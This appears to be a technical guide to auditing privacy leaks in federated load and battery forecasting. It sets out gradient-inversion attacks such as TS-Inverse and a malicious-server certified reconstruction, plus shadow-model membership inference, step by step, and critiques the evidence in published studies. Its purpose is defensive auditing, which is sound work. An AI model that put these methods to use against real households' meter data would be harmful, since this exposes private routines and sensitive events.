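TS-Inverse combines a learned network with a search. In Meijer and colleagues' tests, it generally reconstructed time series much more accurately than earlier attacks.

The attacker first trains a network on auxiliary data to estimate a range for every reading from a gradient. The network outputs four values for each point in the observation and target parts, at the quantile levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The true reading should fall below the 0.1 value 10% of the time, below the 0.3 value 30% of the time, and so on. For a batch of several windows, the network outputs one set of ranges, which reflects how much the windows vary.

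The network learns this from the pinball loss. For a true reading S, an estimate Ŝ and a quantile level τ,

pinball loss = max( τ × (S − Ŝ), (τ − 1) × (S − Ŝ) )

If the true reading is 0.5 and the level is 0.9, an estimate of 0.4 has a loss of 0.09 and an estimate of 0.6 has a loss of 0.01. Because an estimate that is too low has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, training raises the estimate until about one reading in ten lies above it. At the level 0.1, the two losses are swapped. The total training loss is averaged over the readings and the two parts of the window, then summed over the four levels.

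The search then starts from random windows and minimises

Σ |g′ᵢ − gᵢ| + λ_P × periodicity + λ_T × trend + λ_obs × bounds (observations) + λ_tar × bounds (targets)

The λs are weights that the tester chooses. The penalties are

periodicity = average of |Sₜ − Sₜ₊ₚ|

trend = Σ |Sₜ − Lₜ|, where L is the straight line that best fits the window

bounds = Σ [ max(0, Sₜ − upperₜ) + max(0, lowerₜ − Sₜ) ], for the range 0.1–0.9 and again for 0.3–0.7

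Suppose the estimated ranges for a reading are 0.2–0.6 and 0.3–0.5. A dummy reading of 0.75 lies 0.15 above the first range and 0.25 above the second, so it adds 0.40 to the penalty. A reading inside both ranges adds nothing.

In the periodicity penalty, p is the length of one cycle. If p is one day and a window contains a day of observations and a day of targets, the penalty compares each reading with the one at the same time the next day, so it favours reconstructions in which the two days look alike. That helps the attacker on ordinary days but probably hinders the attacker if the family leaves for a holiday in between, so a test should include both kinds of window.

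Whether the penalties help depends on the data and the weights. On the TCN with a batch of four, the best periodicity weight cut the observation error on Electricity 370 from 0.515 to 0.163. On half-hourly data from London, the best weight only cut it from 0.603 to 0.467, and the three other weights increased it. Meijer and colleagues used two random starts for these comparisons and chose the best weights by measuring the error against the true readings. A real attacker would have to tune the weights on auxiliary data, and a tester who wants a realistic result should do the same.

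The last component of TS-Inverse calculates the targets directly if the batch contains one window and the model ends in a fully connected layer. This layer multiplies its inputs h by weights W and adds offsets b to produce the forecast. If the model trains on mean squared error over F target readings, the gradient of each offset is

gradient of bᵢ = (2/F) × (forecastᵢ − targetᵢ)

so

targetᵢ = forecastᵢ − (F/2) × gradient of bᵢ

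The attacker doesn't initially know the forecast, which depends on private readings, but can compute it from h. The gradient of the weights leading to output i is the gradient of bᵢ times h, so dividing it by the gradient of bᵢ gives h. Multiplying h by the weights and adding the offsets then gives the forecast. For example, with 48 target readings, a forecast of 0.30 and an offset gradient of −0.005, the target is 0.30 + 24 × 0.005 = 0.42.

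The attacker then only has to search for the observations. With two or more windows in the batch, the division gives a mixture of the windows, and the attacker has to search for the targets as well.

### How to score a reconstruction

Meijer and colleagues score reconstructions with sMAPE:

sMAPE = average of 2 × |S − Ŝ| / (|S| + |Ŝ|)

This measures each error relative to the size of the reading, which causes problems near zero.

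| True scaled reading | Reconstruction | Absolute error | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

Scaling to between 0 and 1 turns a household's lowest reading into exactly 0 and many of its night-time readings into values close to 0. A reconstruction can get the evening peak nearly right and still have a high sMAPE because of small errors at night. If the true and reconstructed values are both zero, the sMAPE formula divides zero by zero, so the tester has to decide how to count that case. Meijer and colleagues say that squared and absolute errors ranked the attacks in the same order, but the ranking doesn't show how much a reconstruction with a given sMAPE reveals about a home.

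sMAPE can also make a useless reconstruction look good. On Electricity 370, the strongest trend penalty gave the lowest observation error, 0.281 compared with 0.515 without the penalty. Meijer's plots show that the penalty had flattened the reconstructed observations to almost a straight line, which reveals roughly how much the customer used but nothing about when.

Correlation measures how closely the shape of the reconstructed window matches the true one. It is 1 if the two curves have the same shape and near 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores level and scale, so a curve that is too low throughout can still score 1. For household data, correlation should come first, with the average error in kilowatts next to it.

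A reconstruction score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the average daily profile in the auxiliary data, which an attacker could guess without seeing any update. If the reconstruction is no closer to the truth than this profile, the attacker has gained nothing from the update. Meijer and colleagues compared TS-Inverse with earlier attacks but not with this kind of baseline, so it's hard to say whether an sMAPE of 0.5 in their results indicates a leak.

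The baseline matters even more for attacks that learn from auxiliary data, because a network can produce a plausible day of readings while making little use of the gradient. The tester can check for this by giving the attack a gradient from a different household. If the result still fits the original household equally well, the attack is relying on the auxiliary data rather than the gradient.

Random starting points also affect the outcome, so one run isn't enough. Meijer and colleagues used five random starts for their main comparison. An attacker can restart as often as time allows and keep the run with the smallest gradient distance, but can't pick the run with the smallest true error. A fair test reports the average over all runs and the result of the run the attacker would have picked.

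The tester should also attack many windows from many households. Geiping and colleagues found that some photographs were easy to recognise after reconstruction while others leaked almost nothing. Leakage may vary as much between load curves, and an average can hide a few households whose readings leak completely. The share of windows that the attack reconstructs closely is therefore worth reporting too.

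If every run fails, the tester needs to find out whether the search got stuck or the gradient contains too little information. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* proposes a diagnostic that takes little compute and checks whether the attack's objective distinguishes the true data from other candidates. For example, the tester can gradually blend the true window into a random one and compute the gradient distance at each stage. If the distance is clearly smallest at the true window, a better search might find it.

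### How an attacker can know that a reconstruction is right

An auditor can compare a reconstruction with the true readings, but a real attacker has to judge it without them. This is harder for numbers than for photographs of faces, because a wrong row of numbers may look as plausible as the right one. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *No More Guessing* that this difficulty has made numerical data seem safer than it is. The same problem applies to load curves, where an attacker can reject obvious nonsense but can't tell by eye whether a plausible daily curve is the real one.

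TabLeak, an earlier attack on tabular data, repeats the search ten to thirty times and treats the quarter of the values on which the runs agree most as reliable. This is only a rule of thumb, because all the runs can agree on a wrong value. Another attack, SPEAR, calculates the records exactly and lets the attacker verify them with high probability. *SPEAR++* (2025) extends it to larger batches. Diana and colleagues point out that these methods require the batch to have fewer records than each record has values, which is rare for tables. Load data can easily meet this condition, for example with a batch of 32 windows of 48 past readings each, so anyone whose forecaster starts with a fully connected ReLU layer should consider this kind of attack.

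Diana and colleagues' own attack gives the attacker a mathematical certificate. It requires a malicious server, which sends out weights designed for the attack instead of the real model. It works as follows:

1. The server gives every unit in the first layer the same weights but a different threshold. Each unit computes the same weighted sum of a record's values and passes a signal on only if the sum exceeds its threshold.
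2. The server subtracts the gradients of two units with neighbouring thresholds, after rescaling them. Records that activate both units cancel out, leaving only the records whose sums lie between the two thresholds.
3. In the next round, the server divides each interval that contains records into smaller ones and draws new random weights for the last layer.
4. The server checks whether the old difference is a weighted sum of the new ones. If two records still share an interval, the new weights have mixed them in different proportions, and the check fails. If the check succeeds, each record is alone in its interval, with probability 1.
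5. The server divides the difference for an isolated record by the matching difference for the offsets, which gives the record exactly. It then finds the target with a search over a single number.

On census records from California, the attack recovered all 2,048 of one client's records in 11 rounds and verified them by round 12. The best earlier attack of this kind needed 20 rounds under favourable conditions. After four rounds it had found nearly 1,000 correct records but also about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

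The certificate becomes less reliable if clients train locally for several steps. With 1,024 records, 30 attack rounds and one to five local passes over the data, the attack recovered about 260 to 860 records. It also accepted some false records, usually less than a fifth of the total.

Diana and colleagues didn't test load curves, and their regression models had a single output. For models with several outputs, the server has to set the last layer so that all the errors combine into one number, which isn't enough to determine 48 targets. Failing to recover the targets may not protect the household much. If the windows advance one day at a time, the targets of one window are the observations of the next, so the attacker gets nearly all the readings from the observations alone.

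An attacker can check reconstructed load data in ways that aren't possible with census records. The same reading appears in several overlapping windows and affects the updates in several rounds, so an attacker can see whether separate reconstructions agree on it. A supplier could also compare a reconstructed month with the customer's bill. An audit should therefore report how many windows an attack recovers and how many of those an attacker could confirm.

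### Code for an audit

The researchers behind most of these attacks have published their code.

| Repository | Attack | Notes for load data |
|---|---|---|
| ts-inverse | TS-Inverse, by Meijer and colleagues | Written for forecasting models |
| dlg | Squared distance, by Zhu and colleagues | The original version |
| invertinggradients | Cosine distance, by Geiping and colleagues | Written for images, with the smoothness penalty |
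| breaching | Toolkit from Jonas Geiping | Meijer used it for the squared distance with a newer search method |
| Learning_to_Invert | Learned map, by Wu and colleagues | Needs extra code to reconstruct both observations and targets |
| DropoutInversionAttack | Cosine distance for models with dropout | Also reconstructs which parts of the network were off |

The TCN in Meijer's tests uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. A search that doesn't account for this compares gradients from two different networks.

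Before testing their own scheme, auditors should run the code on an easy case, such as one window of the public London data and a small fully connected network. In Meijer and colleagues' tests, TS-Inverse and the squared-distance attack with the newer search method recovered such windows almost exactly, so a failure with either points to a mistake in the test. The other attacks are unsuitable for this check because they missed the targets, the observations or both on these windows. Auditors can then change one setting at a time, such as the batch size or the number of local steps, until the test matches the real scheme.

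## Judge what reconstruction tests have shown for electricity and battery data

In the easiest case for an attacker, a gradient computed from one window of load data can reveal nearly every reading in that window. Results are mixed when the batch contains four windows. The one detailed study of batteries doesn't measure how much of the data an attacker would recover.

Most of the evidence on load data comes from Meijer and colleagues, who attacked four forecasting models on four data sets. Three of the data sets contain electricity readings: Electricity 370, half-hourly readings from London homes, and the private set of 37 households. The fourth contains hourly air-quality measurements. The results below are for unprotected gradients.

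### One window in the batch

Fully connected networks leak the most. When TS-Inverse reconstructed Electricity 370 readings from a fully connected network, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) was about 0.000002. From a temporal convolutional network (TCN), it reconstructed the targets almost exactly, but the error on the observations was 0.097 for Electricity 370 and 0.194 for the London meters.

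The table converts these errors into watts to make them easier to judge. The conversion assumes that every reading in a window is off by the same proportion and that the customer's lowest reading is close to zero. The rows for four windows come from the tests of the periodicity penalty, which favours reconstructions whose two days look alike.

| Model and batch | Data | Error (sMAPE) | A reading of 500 W comes out as |
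|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 window | Electricity 370 | 0.000002 | 499.999 or 500.001 W |
| TCN, 1 window | Electricity 370 | 0.097 | 454 or 551 W |
| TCN, 1 window | London | 0.194 | 412 or 607 W |
| TCN, 4 windows, no periodicity penalty | Electricity 370 | 0.515 | 295 or 847 W |
| TCN, 4 windows, no periodicity penalty | London | 0.603 | 268 or 932 W |
| TCN, 4 windows, best periodicity weight | Electricity 370 | 0.163 | 425 or 589 W |
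| TCN, 4 windows, best periodicity weight | London | 0.467 | 311 or 805 W |

As a rough baseline for blind guessing, two unrelated lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an average sMAPE of 0.77. Real load curves are mostly near the bottom of their range, so two unrelated days would give a somewhat different figure. Still, an error of 0.6 is much closer to guessing than to a reconstruction, while an error of 0.1 or 0.2 preserves the shape of the day.

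The fully connected result is precise enough for the matching that Voyez and colleagues described, provided the attacker knows the customer's scale.

The TCN result is more serious than it looks, because the targets are private readings too. If a meter moves its window forward one day at a time and sends one gradient per window, the targets of a year's gradients cover every day except the first, so the blur in the observations affects only that day.

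### Why a second window makes such a difference

When a batch contains two windows, the division that reveals the last layer's input gives only a mixture of the two inputs. For the simplest forecaster, the amount that remains hidden can be calculated exactly.

Take a model with a single layer that maps the observations straight to the forecast. Let h₁ and h₂ be the observation parts of the two windows, and e₁ and e₂ their lists of forecast errors. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient consists of two sums:

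gradient of the offsets = e₁ + e₂

gradient of the weights = e₁h₁ᵀ + e₂h₂ᵀ

Now replace the two observation parts with any two different points on the straight line through them, that is, with windows of the form

h(t) = h₁ + t × (h₂ − h₁)

The errors, and therefore the targets, can always change in a way that leaves both sums the same. So the attacker can learn from the gradient which line the two windows lie on, but not where on it they are.

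For example, the three-reading windows (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) can produce exactly the same gradient as (0.1, 0.2, 1.0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.0). The attacker can't tell whether the third readings were 0.8 and 0.4 or 1.0 and 0.0. But the middle reading is 0.2 at every point on the line through the two windows, so it leaks exactly. In a real home, this would apply to any half hour in which both windows show the same consumption, such as a steady standby load at night.

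No amount of computing can resolve this ambiguity for the single-layer model. The attacker needs outside knowledge, for example that scaled readings lie between 0 and 1 or that neighbouring days tend to look alike. The penalties in TS-Inverse encode this kind of knowledge. Networks with hidden layers give the attacker more information, because different windows activate different parts of the network.

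The TCN results in the table are consistent with this. Without the periodicity penalty, going from one window to four raised the error on the observations about fivefold on Electricity 370 and threefold on the London data. The penalty removed most of that increase on Electricity 370. On the London data, the attack still worked poorly with the penalty, even though Meijer and colleagues had chosen its weight by looking at the true readings.

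The other two penalties did not eliminate the gap either. The trend penalty lowered the error on Electricity 370 only by flattening the curve. The bounds penalty can reject values that no window in the batch is likely to contain, but its single set of ranges can't be used to match readings to windows.

A batch of four does not make the data safe, because the attack reconstructed the targets much more accurately than the observations. On Electricity 370, the error for the targets was only 0.13 when the attack used the absolute distance. An error of that size would turn a 500 W reading into roughly 440 or 570 W. If the windows move forward a day at a time and the attacker can put them in the right order, the targets alone are again enough to rebuild most of the load curve.

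### Electricity 370 is mostly not households

The strongest results at four windows come from Electricity 370, which is probably weak evidence about homes. The data set's original page, *ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014* (Trindade, 2015), describes its customers only as "370 points/clients", and the data card for Hugging Face's *electricity load diagrams* calls the same 370 series substations. Research papers sometimes describe them as households.

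*Load forecasting through functional clustering and ensemble learning* (Rodrigues and Trindade, 2018) describes the clients most clearly. They were clients of a Portuguese energy trading company and included offices, factories, hotels, schools and shopping malls. One group was mainly public substations, which explains part of the confusion, and another contained four cogeneration plants.

The size of the loads also supports this conclusion. Many of the series average tens of kilowatts or more, whereas a home that uses 3,500 kWh a year averages 0.4 kW.

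This matters because electricity use at a shop or office with fixed opening hours varies much less from day to day than a family's. A penalty that favors similar days should therefore help an attacker more with such customers, and it did. It removed about two-thirds of the error on Electricity 370 and less than a quarter on the London data. The two datasets also differ in other ways, including interval length, so customer type may not fully explain the gap. The London figures are the better guide for household meters.

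The file also contains artificial zeros. Trindade notes that clients who joined after 2011 have zeros for the time before they joined, and that every series is zero between 1:00 and 2:00 on the day the clocks change in March. These zeros can distort the scaling and the score.

Suppose a factory never uses less than 40 kW and peaks at 100 kW. One night it uses 42 kW, and the attack reconstructs 44 kW. If the scaling starts from the true minimum of 40 kW, the two values become 0.033 and 0.067, and the sMAPE is 0.67. If an artificial zero sets the minimum, they become 0.42 and 0.44, and the sMAPE is 0.05. The error is 2 kW in both cases. Anyone who repeats the tests on this data should remove the artificial zeros first, and should check how the researchers scaled each data set before comparing sMAPE values between them.

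### Extreme values and early training

In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Home Applications Using Gradient Inversion Algorithms*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks on household data and found that small batches, few training iterations and extreme values were the most likely to cause leaks.

The finding on batch size agrees with the results from TS-Inverse. The finding on iterations makes sense under either meaning of "iterations". If it means the steps a client takes before sending an update, fewer steps bring the update closer to a single gradient. If it means how long the shared model has been training, an early model makes large errors on every window, so every window strongly affects the gradient.

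Extreme values leak for a related reason. When an attacker divides the gradient for one output of the last layer by the gradient of its offset, the result is a weighted average of the windows, in which each window's weight is its forecast error:

recovered input = (e₁h₁ + e₂h₂ + … ) / (e₁ + e₂ + … )

Suppose a batch has 32 windows. The model's error is +0.02 on 16 of them and −0.02 on 15. In the last window, a family plugs in a new electric car for the first time, and the error is 0.60. The errors add up to 0.62, so this window gets a weight of 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97. The other windows have weights of about +0.03 or −0.03 and largely cancel out. The attacker therefore recovers something very close to the input for the day of the new car, despite the batch of 32.

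A large batch therefore protects ordinary days better than unusual ones. The unusual days are often the ones a household would most like to keep private, such as a party, the first week with a newborn, or the return from a long absence. An audit that picks its test windows at random will mostly pick ordinary days, so testers should add windows that the model forecasts badly and report those results separately.

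### The battery study

Federated learning could let carmakers predict how electric-car batteries age without collecting each car's records, which can reveal mileage, driving patterns and battery health. *Privacy Auditing of Lithium-Ion Battery Ageing Model by Recovering Time-Series Data* (Sudars et al., 2025) tested whether an attacker could rebuild such records from a client's update, and whether noise would prevent it.

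The data came from ten commercial lithium-ion cells that other researchers had charged and discharged for 23 months. They discharged the cells following a standard city driving cycle, so the data don't reflect any real driver's habits. The model was a transformer, a type of neural network that weighs all parts of a sequence against one another. For each example, it took in 3,840 current and voltage values and predicted 1,920 values describing the change in capacity.

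Sudars and colleagues tried two attacks, assuming that the attacker sees one client's update before the server combines it with others. The first starts with a random signal and tries random changes, keeping only those that bring the signal's gradient closer to the captured one. The second draws candidates from a prepared set of signals.

They ran both attacks with and without differential privacy, which here meant capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise. The errors settled at these levels:

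| Attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.0000005 | 0.0000015 |
| Prepared set of signals | 0.0000000001 | 0.000000001 |

Sudars and colleagues conclude from the higher errors with noise that differential privacy keeps the reconstructed signal at a certain level of error. The table doesn't support this, because the only error they define is the mean squared difference between the captured gradient and the one computed from the attacker's guess. It isn't the error of the reconstructed signal, which would be in volts or amperes.

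If the captured gradient contains noise, it will differ from the gradient computed from the reconstructed signal, even if the reconstruction is perfect. A higher gradient error with noise could therefore occur after a successful attack or a failed one, and the error alone isn't enough to tell which.

It is also hard to say whether an error of 0.0000015 is small. If a model has a million weights and its gradient has length 1, the average squared entry is 0.000001, so an attacker who guessed zero for every entry would get that error without learning anything.

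The noise levels raise a further doubt. Sudars and colleagues used noise multipliers of 1.1 and 1.15, which means that the standard deviation of the noise is 1.1 or 1.15 times the cap on the size of one example's gradient. If the client averages over a batch of B examples with a cap of C, the noise alone adds an error of

(1.1 × C / B)²

With a cap of 1 and a batch of 32, this is about 0.0012, roughly 800 times the larger of the two errors with noise (0.0000015). To match that error, the cap would have to be about 0.001 times the batch size. So either the cap was very small, or the gradient under attack contained much less noise than expected from the multipliers.

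The two noise multipliers differ by less than 5%, so comparing them shows little about how protection grows with noise. The study also doesn't report the privacy budget, ε, which measures the strength of the privacy guarantee. ε depends on the share of the data used at each step, the number of steps and the small allowed probability of failure, as well as the noise multiplier. In the worst case, adding noise raised the model's training error from 0.01 to 0.05.

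The second attack's errors may be very low because the attacker was choosing from a list that contained the right answer. Sudars and colleagues took the prepared signals from a battery they had kept out of training, and their description suggests that they computed the gradients under attack by combining pieces of the same set. A real attacker might have recordings from similar batteries but wouldn't have the victim's own.

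The most direct evidence of leakage is a plot of one original signal and its reconstruction. The two agree closely until about time step 60, when the original changes suddenly and the reconstruction drifts away. One partly recovered signal is a reason to test such models properly, but it doesn't show how much battery data leaks in general. The study also doesn't measure whether noise would have stopped the leak. A test that could settle these questions would report the reconstruction error in volts and amperes over many signals, compare it with the error of an attacker who guesses from the standard driving cycle, and state the privacy budget.

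### How far the results carry over to a real scheme

The tests assume that the attacker knows the model and training settings, which is realistic for a server operator. Auxiliary data from the victim's own history is a bigger advantage, but TS-Inverse needs it only for its bounds penalty. Without it, the method can still calculate the targets exactly and recover windows from a fully connected network by gradient search. The most alarming results for load data therefore depend least on favourable assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

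The reconstruction errors above depend on the batch and on the form of the update. They are for one gradient from one or four windows. With federated averaging, a meter might send the sum of 50 gradients from batches of 32 windows, or 1,600 windows in total, and it's unsafe to extrapolate from them to that case in either direction.

Meijer and colleagues tested only one customer per data set, so their results can't show whether another customer's readings would leak more easily. More random starts wouldn't change that.

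Tests on images suggest that realistic conditions defeat many attacks. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* covers attacks on modern image classifiers and object detectors under conditions that favour the attacker, with known labels, one local step and, in nearly all the tests, a single image per batch. Most of the models still resisted. Attacks on Swin-T, the classifier that leaked most, produced a partly recognisable reconstruction from a batch of one photograph but almost pure noise from a batch of two. *SoK*, a review of the field by Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), likewise found that these attacks are much more limited in practice than early demonstrations implied.

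This reassurance may not hold for load forecasting. The image study leaves open whether its conclusions apply to other types of data. It excluded attacks that learn from auxiliary data and attacks that calculate the data directly, and TS-Inverse does both. According to the study, small networks working on low-resolution images also resemble the configurations it found vulnerable.

Load data is closer to that end of the scale. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, while a two-day window of half-hourly readings has 96. A batch of 32 such windows has 3,072 numbers, the same as a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, attacks on two of the five classifiers in the image study reconstructed the photographs accurately from any starting point. The amount of data is therefore not an obstacle in itself, but a batch of windows is harder to attack than one photograph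 with the same number of values, because the attacker also has to separate the windows.

On the other hand, the image attackers already knew the labels. A forecasting attacker has to recover the targets as well.

The image study also showed that an attack can fail because the computer stores numbers with too little precision. For one object detector, the gradient distance changed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between random noise and the true image. The attack failed in the usual single precision but partly succeeded in double precision. A tester whose attack on load data fails should repeat it in double precision before concluding that the gradient is safe.

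A real scheme also gives an attacker many more attempts than a test with one update does. Suppose a household has a year of half-hourly readings, cut into 17,425 overlapping windows, and sends one gradient from 32 randomly chosen windows in each of 100 rounds. If an attack succeeded on one batch in ten, it would recover 320 windows, and each reading in the middle of the year would have about an 83% chance of being in at least one of them. The 10% rate is hypothetical, since the results above stop at batches of four. The calculation only shows that an average success rate of 10% per update would not mean that 90% of the readings stay private.

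This kind of uncertainty has already affected decisions about real projects. In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the Swedish data protection authority concluded in 2023 that an attack could expose sensitive information that the model weights might contain, although it considered such attacks difficult. The providers did not extend the project.

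## Test whether a household's or a machine's data was used in training

In membership inference, an attacker who already holds some data, such as a household's load curve, tries to find out whether the developers trained the model on it. Besides this data, the attacker needs only the finished model, whereas gradient inversion requires an update, which few people besides the server's operator can see.

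The attack works because a model usually forecasts its training data slightly better than other data. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues measured this gap on electricity customers in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025). On a version of sMAPE that runs from 0 to 1, one of their models had an error of 0.047 for customers it had trained on and 0.065 for customers it had never seen. The gap was there even though they had stopped training once forecasts for a separate group of customers no longer improved, a common precaution against memorisation.

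An attacker who can send the model past readings and get a forecast back can compute the forecast error without seeing any weights. An app that only forecasts each customer's own load gives an attacker much less information.

### When membership is a secret

If a supplier trains a model on all its customers, finding a household in the training data shows only that it is a customer. Revealing membership becomes harmful when the developers chose the households for a sensitive reason, such as unpaid bills. *Membership inference attacks on machine learning models* gives the example of a model associated with a disease, where knowing that a patient's record was in the training data can reveal that the patient has the disease.

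The attacker must already have the household's readings, and learns only whether the household's data was used in training. The likely attackers are therefore parties such as a former supplier or the maker of an energy app.

Companies can be more exposed than households, because an attacker can sometimes write down the record to test for without stealing any data. *Collaborative Drug Discovery* (2022) covers drug companies that train a shared model on chemical compounds. An attacker can use the shared parameters to find out that a particular company has a given compound in its data, which hints at the drugs it is working on. Similarly, a maintenance firm with a copy of a machine's fault recording could find out which factory's model was trained on it.

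Membership inference attacks often assume more knowledge than a real attacker would have, as Johansson and Olsson (2025) note in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Models*, the master's thesis behind the paper. Researchers still use them to audit models as well, by measuring how much a model has memorised.

### One window or one household

An attacker can test whether the developers trained on a particular window or a particular household. The attacker has one forecast to judge for a window, but can combine evidence from hundreds or thousands of windows for a household.

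Johansson and Olsson consider whether a household's data was used in training more important for privacy than whether a single window was, because the household question concerns a real person and a single window may be ambiguous. An audit that tests only single windows can make a leaky model look safe.

### From shadow models to a verdict

The likelihood ratio attack, known as LiRA, shows the method most clearly. Applied to a household, it works as follows:

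1. Collect load curves from a pool of customers that includes the household, and find out the model's architecture and training settings.
2. Train many imitations of the model, called shadow models, each on a random half of the pool. The household's data goes into about half of them, and the attacker knows which ones.
3. Send one of the household's windows through every shadow model and compute an error signal, such as the average absolute error of the forecast. This gives one group of errors from models that trained on the household ("in") and another from models that didn't ("out").
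4. Fit a bell curve to each group.
5. Send the same window through the real model, compute its error, and compare how well the two curves explain it:

 likelihood ratio = probability of this error under "in" / probability of this error under "out"

6. Do the same for the household's other windows and multiply the ratios.
7. Conclude that the household was in the training data if the product exceeds a threshold. The attacker sets the threshold so that only a small share of outsiders, for example 0.1%, would exceed it. This share is the false-positive rate.

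The attacker needs shadow models because some homes are easy to forecast. An empty flat has a low error under any model, so a low error alone doesn't show that a home's data was used in training.

An attacker who can't train shadow models on the household's data has only the "out" curve. The score then depends on how unusual the real model's error would be for a model that wasn't trained on that data. This is called the offline version of the attack, and the version that uses both curves is called the online version.

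### Weak evidence that adds up

Suppose the shadow models trained on a household forecast one of its days with an average error of 0.050, and those trained without it have an average error of 0.052, with a standard deviation of 0.010 in both groups. If the real model's error is 0.049, the likelihood ratio is about 1.04, which is almost no evidence that the household was in the training data. A typical ratio for members, the households that were in the training data, would be 1.02. At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, a test on this single day would identify only 0.19% of members.

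Now suppose the attacker has 365 days, each with the same small gap, and the errors on different days are independent. Multiplying 1.02 by itself 365 times gives about 1,400. At the same false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would detect about 77% of members.

Overlapping windows break the assumption of independence. Johansson and colleagues cut 15,000 hourly readings per customer into windows of 100 past hours and 20 future hours, each starting one hour after the last. This gives 14,881 windows per customer, but neighbouring windows share 119 of their 120 readings. Only 125 windows would fit in the 15,000 hours without overlapping.

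Multiplying 1.02 by itself 14,881 times would give about 10¹²⁸, which implies more certainty than the data can support. Multiplying the values assumes they are independent, which Johansson and colleagues describe as a simplifying assumption. The product isn't a probability, but it can still rank households, and a threshold based on real households outside the training data corrects for much of the exaggeration.

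### Electricity customers and brain waves

Johansson and colleagues tested several attacks on the Electricity 370 data and on brain-wave recordings from a hospital. In each run, they drew 100 people or customers at random. They trained the model on data from 20 of them, used 20 to decide when to stop training, kept 20 as outsiders and left 40 for the offline attacker. Each shadow-model attack used 64 shadow models.

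The attacks targeted two forecasters: an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a series step by step, and N-HiTS, a newer one that combines forecasts at several time scales. Both were trained in one place rather than by federated learning, so the results apply to finished models.

The table gives the best result of any attack, averaged over five runs. The column for windows shows results at a 0.1% false positive rate, and the columns for individuals show results with no false positives.

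| Data and model | Windows detected, online | Individuals detected, online | Individuals detected, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.66% | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.78% | 38% | 9% |
| Brain waves, N-HiTS | 23.32% | 100% | 42% |
| Brain waves, LSTM | 3.79% | 41% | 19% |

With a stricter false-positive rate of 0.01%, the best attacks detected 2.94% of the electricity windows for N-HiTS and 2.57% for the LSTM.

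The attack that found 73% of the electricity customers detected only 0.97% of their windows, a gap as large as expected from the arithmetic. Several attacks on N-HiTS found every person in the brain-wave data in all five runs, but no attack achieved this on electricity data. Johansson and colleagues' statement that attacks on individuals often achieve perfect detection therefore does not apply to the electricity customers.

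They suggest three reasons for the difference. The brain-wave data had three channels instead of one, readings every 4 milliseconds instead of every hour, and patterns that are highly specific to each person, whereas electricity customers have more similar routines.

The 73% was measured with the threshold set at the highest score among only 20 outsiders, which is why there were no false positives. A new outsider would exceed that threshold about one time in 21, or 5%. If a supplier had trained on 1,000 of its 100,000 customers, an attack with these rates would flag about 730 members and 4,700 outsiders.

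By the same logic, a useless attack would place about 5% of the members above the threshold by chance. The offline results of 9% and 13% for electricity are therefore close to what guessing would give, especially since they are the best of many variants.

The online attacker also had a big advantage in holding complete load curves for everyone in the training data, which normally only a supplier would have. Johansson and colleagues trained the online shadow models on random halves of the 40 customers under test, 20 of whom were the real training customers.

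Electricity 370 is weak evidence about homes, and Johansson and colleagues kept only customers who average at least 50 kW. It is still unclear whether homes are easier or harder to detect, because a family's load curve is distinctive but also erratic, and a model may learn less from an erratic curve.

### Forecast length and number of participants

Johansson and colleagues also tested forecasts of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours, running online attacks on N-HiTS models trained on the electricity data. Windows were generally easier to detect with longer forecasts for all three attacks they compared. A longer forecast gives the attacker more errors to examine.

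The results for whole customers were less clear. One attack kept improving up to 80 hours, but the two based on LiRA did best at around 20 hours and then got worse. The experiment used a single random split of the customers, so a different split could easily change the details.

Training on more customers made both windows and customers harder to detect. The comparison used training groups of 10, 20 and 40 customers, with five runs per size. With more customers, each one has less influence on the model. A supplier's model might train on thousands of homes, which should reduce the leakage further, but the comparison did not include groups that large.

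On brain-wave data, attacks on individuals worked well even when the attacker had only a small fraction of each person's windows. Someone with a few months of a household's readings may therefore be almost as dangerous as someone with all of them, though nobody has tested this on electricity data.

N-HiTS leaked more about electricity customers than the LSTM, but its average forecasting error on unseen customers was about 17% lower. Johansson and Olsson think N-HiTS leaks more because it fits the training data more closely.

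### Trend and seasonality as clues

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models*, Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues (2024) looked for signals better suited to time series than plain forecast error. They reasoned that a model would reproduce the trend and repeating cycles of its training data especially well. They estimated the trend by fitting a smooth curve with a few terms, and the cycles with a Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies. They then trained classifiers on the differences in trend and cycles between the true series and the forecast.

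The experiments used six forecasting models on brain waves from 32 patients and heart traces from 600 people, but no electricity data. The best combinations of signals raised the attack's average AUC by 3% to 26% compared with squared error alone, depending on the model. AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random outsider, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

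On heart traces, with 1% false positives, the seasonality signal raised the detection rate from 34% to 99% for PatchTST, a model with 3 million weights, but only from 1% to 3% for DLinear, which has about 800 weights. For three of the other four models, the detection rate on heart traces stayed at or below 4% whatever the signal.

Johansson and colleagues reran this kind of attack on their own brain-wave models and did little better than guessing. Johansson and Olsson suspect that Koren and colleagues' models had overfitted, or memorised their training data. The two teams also scaled their errors differently, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

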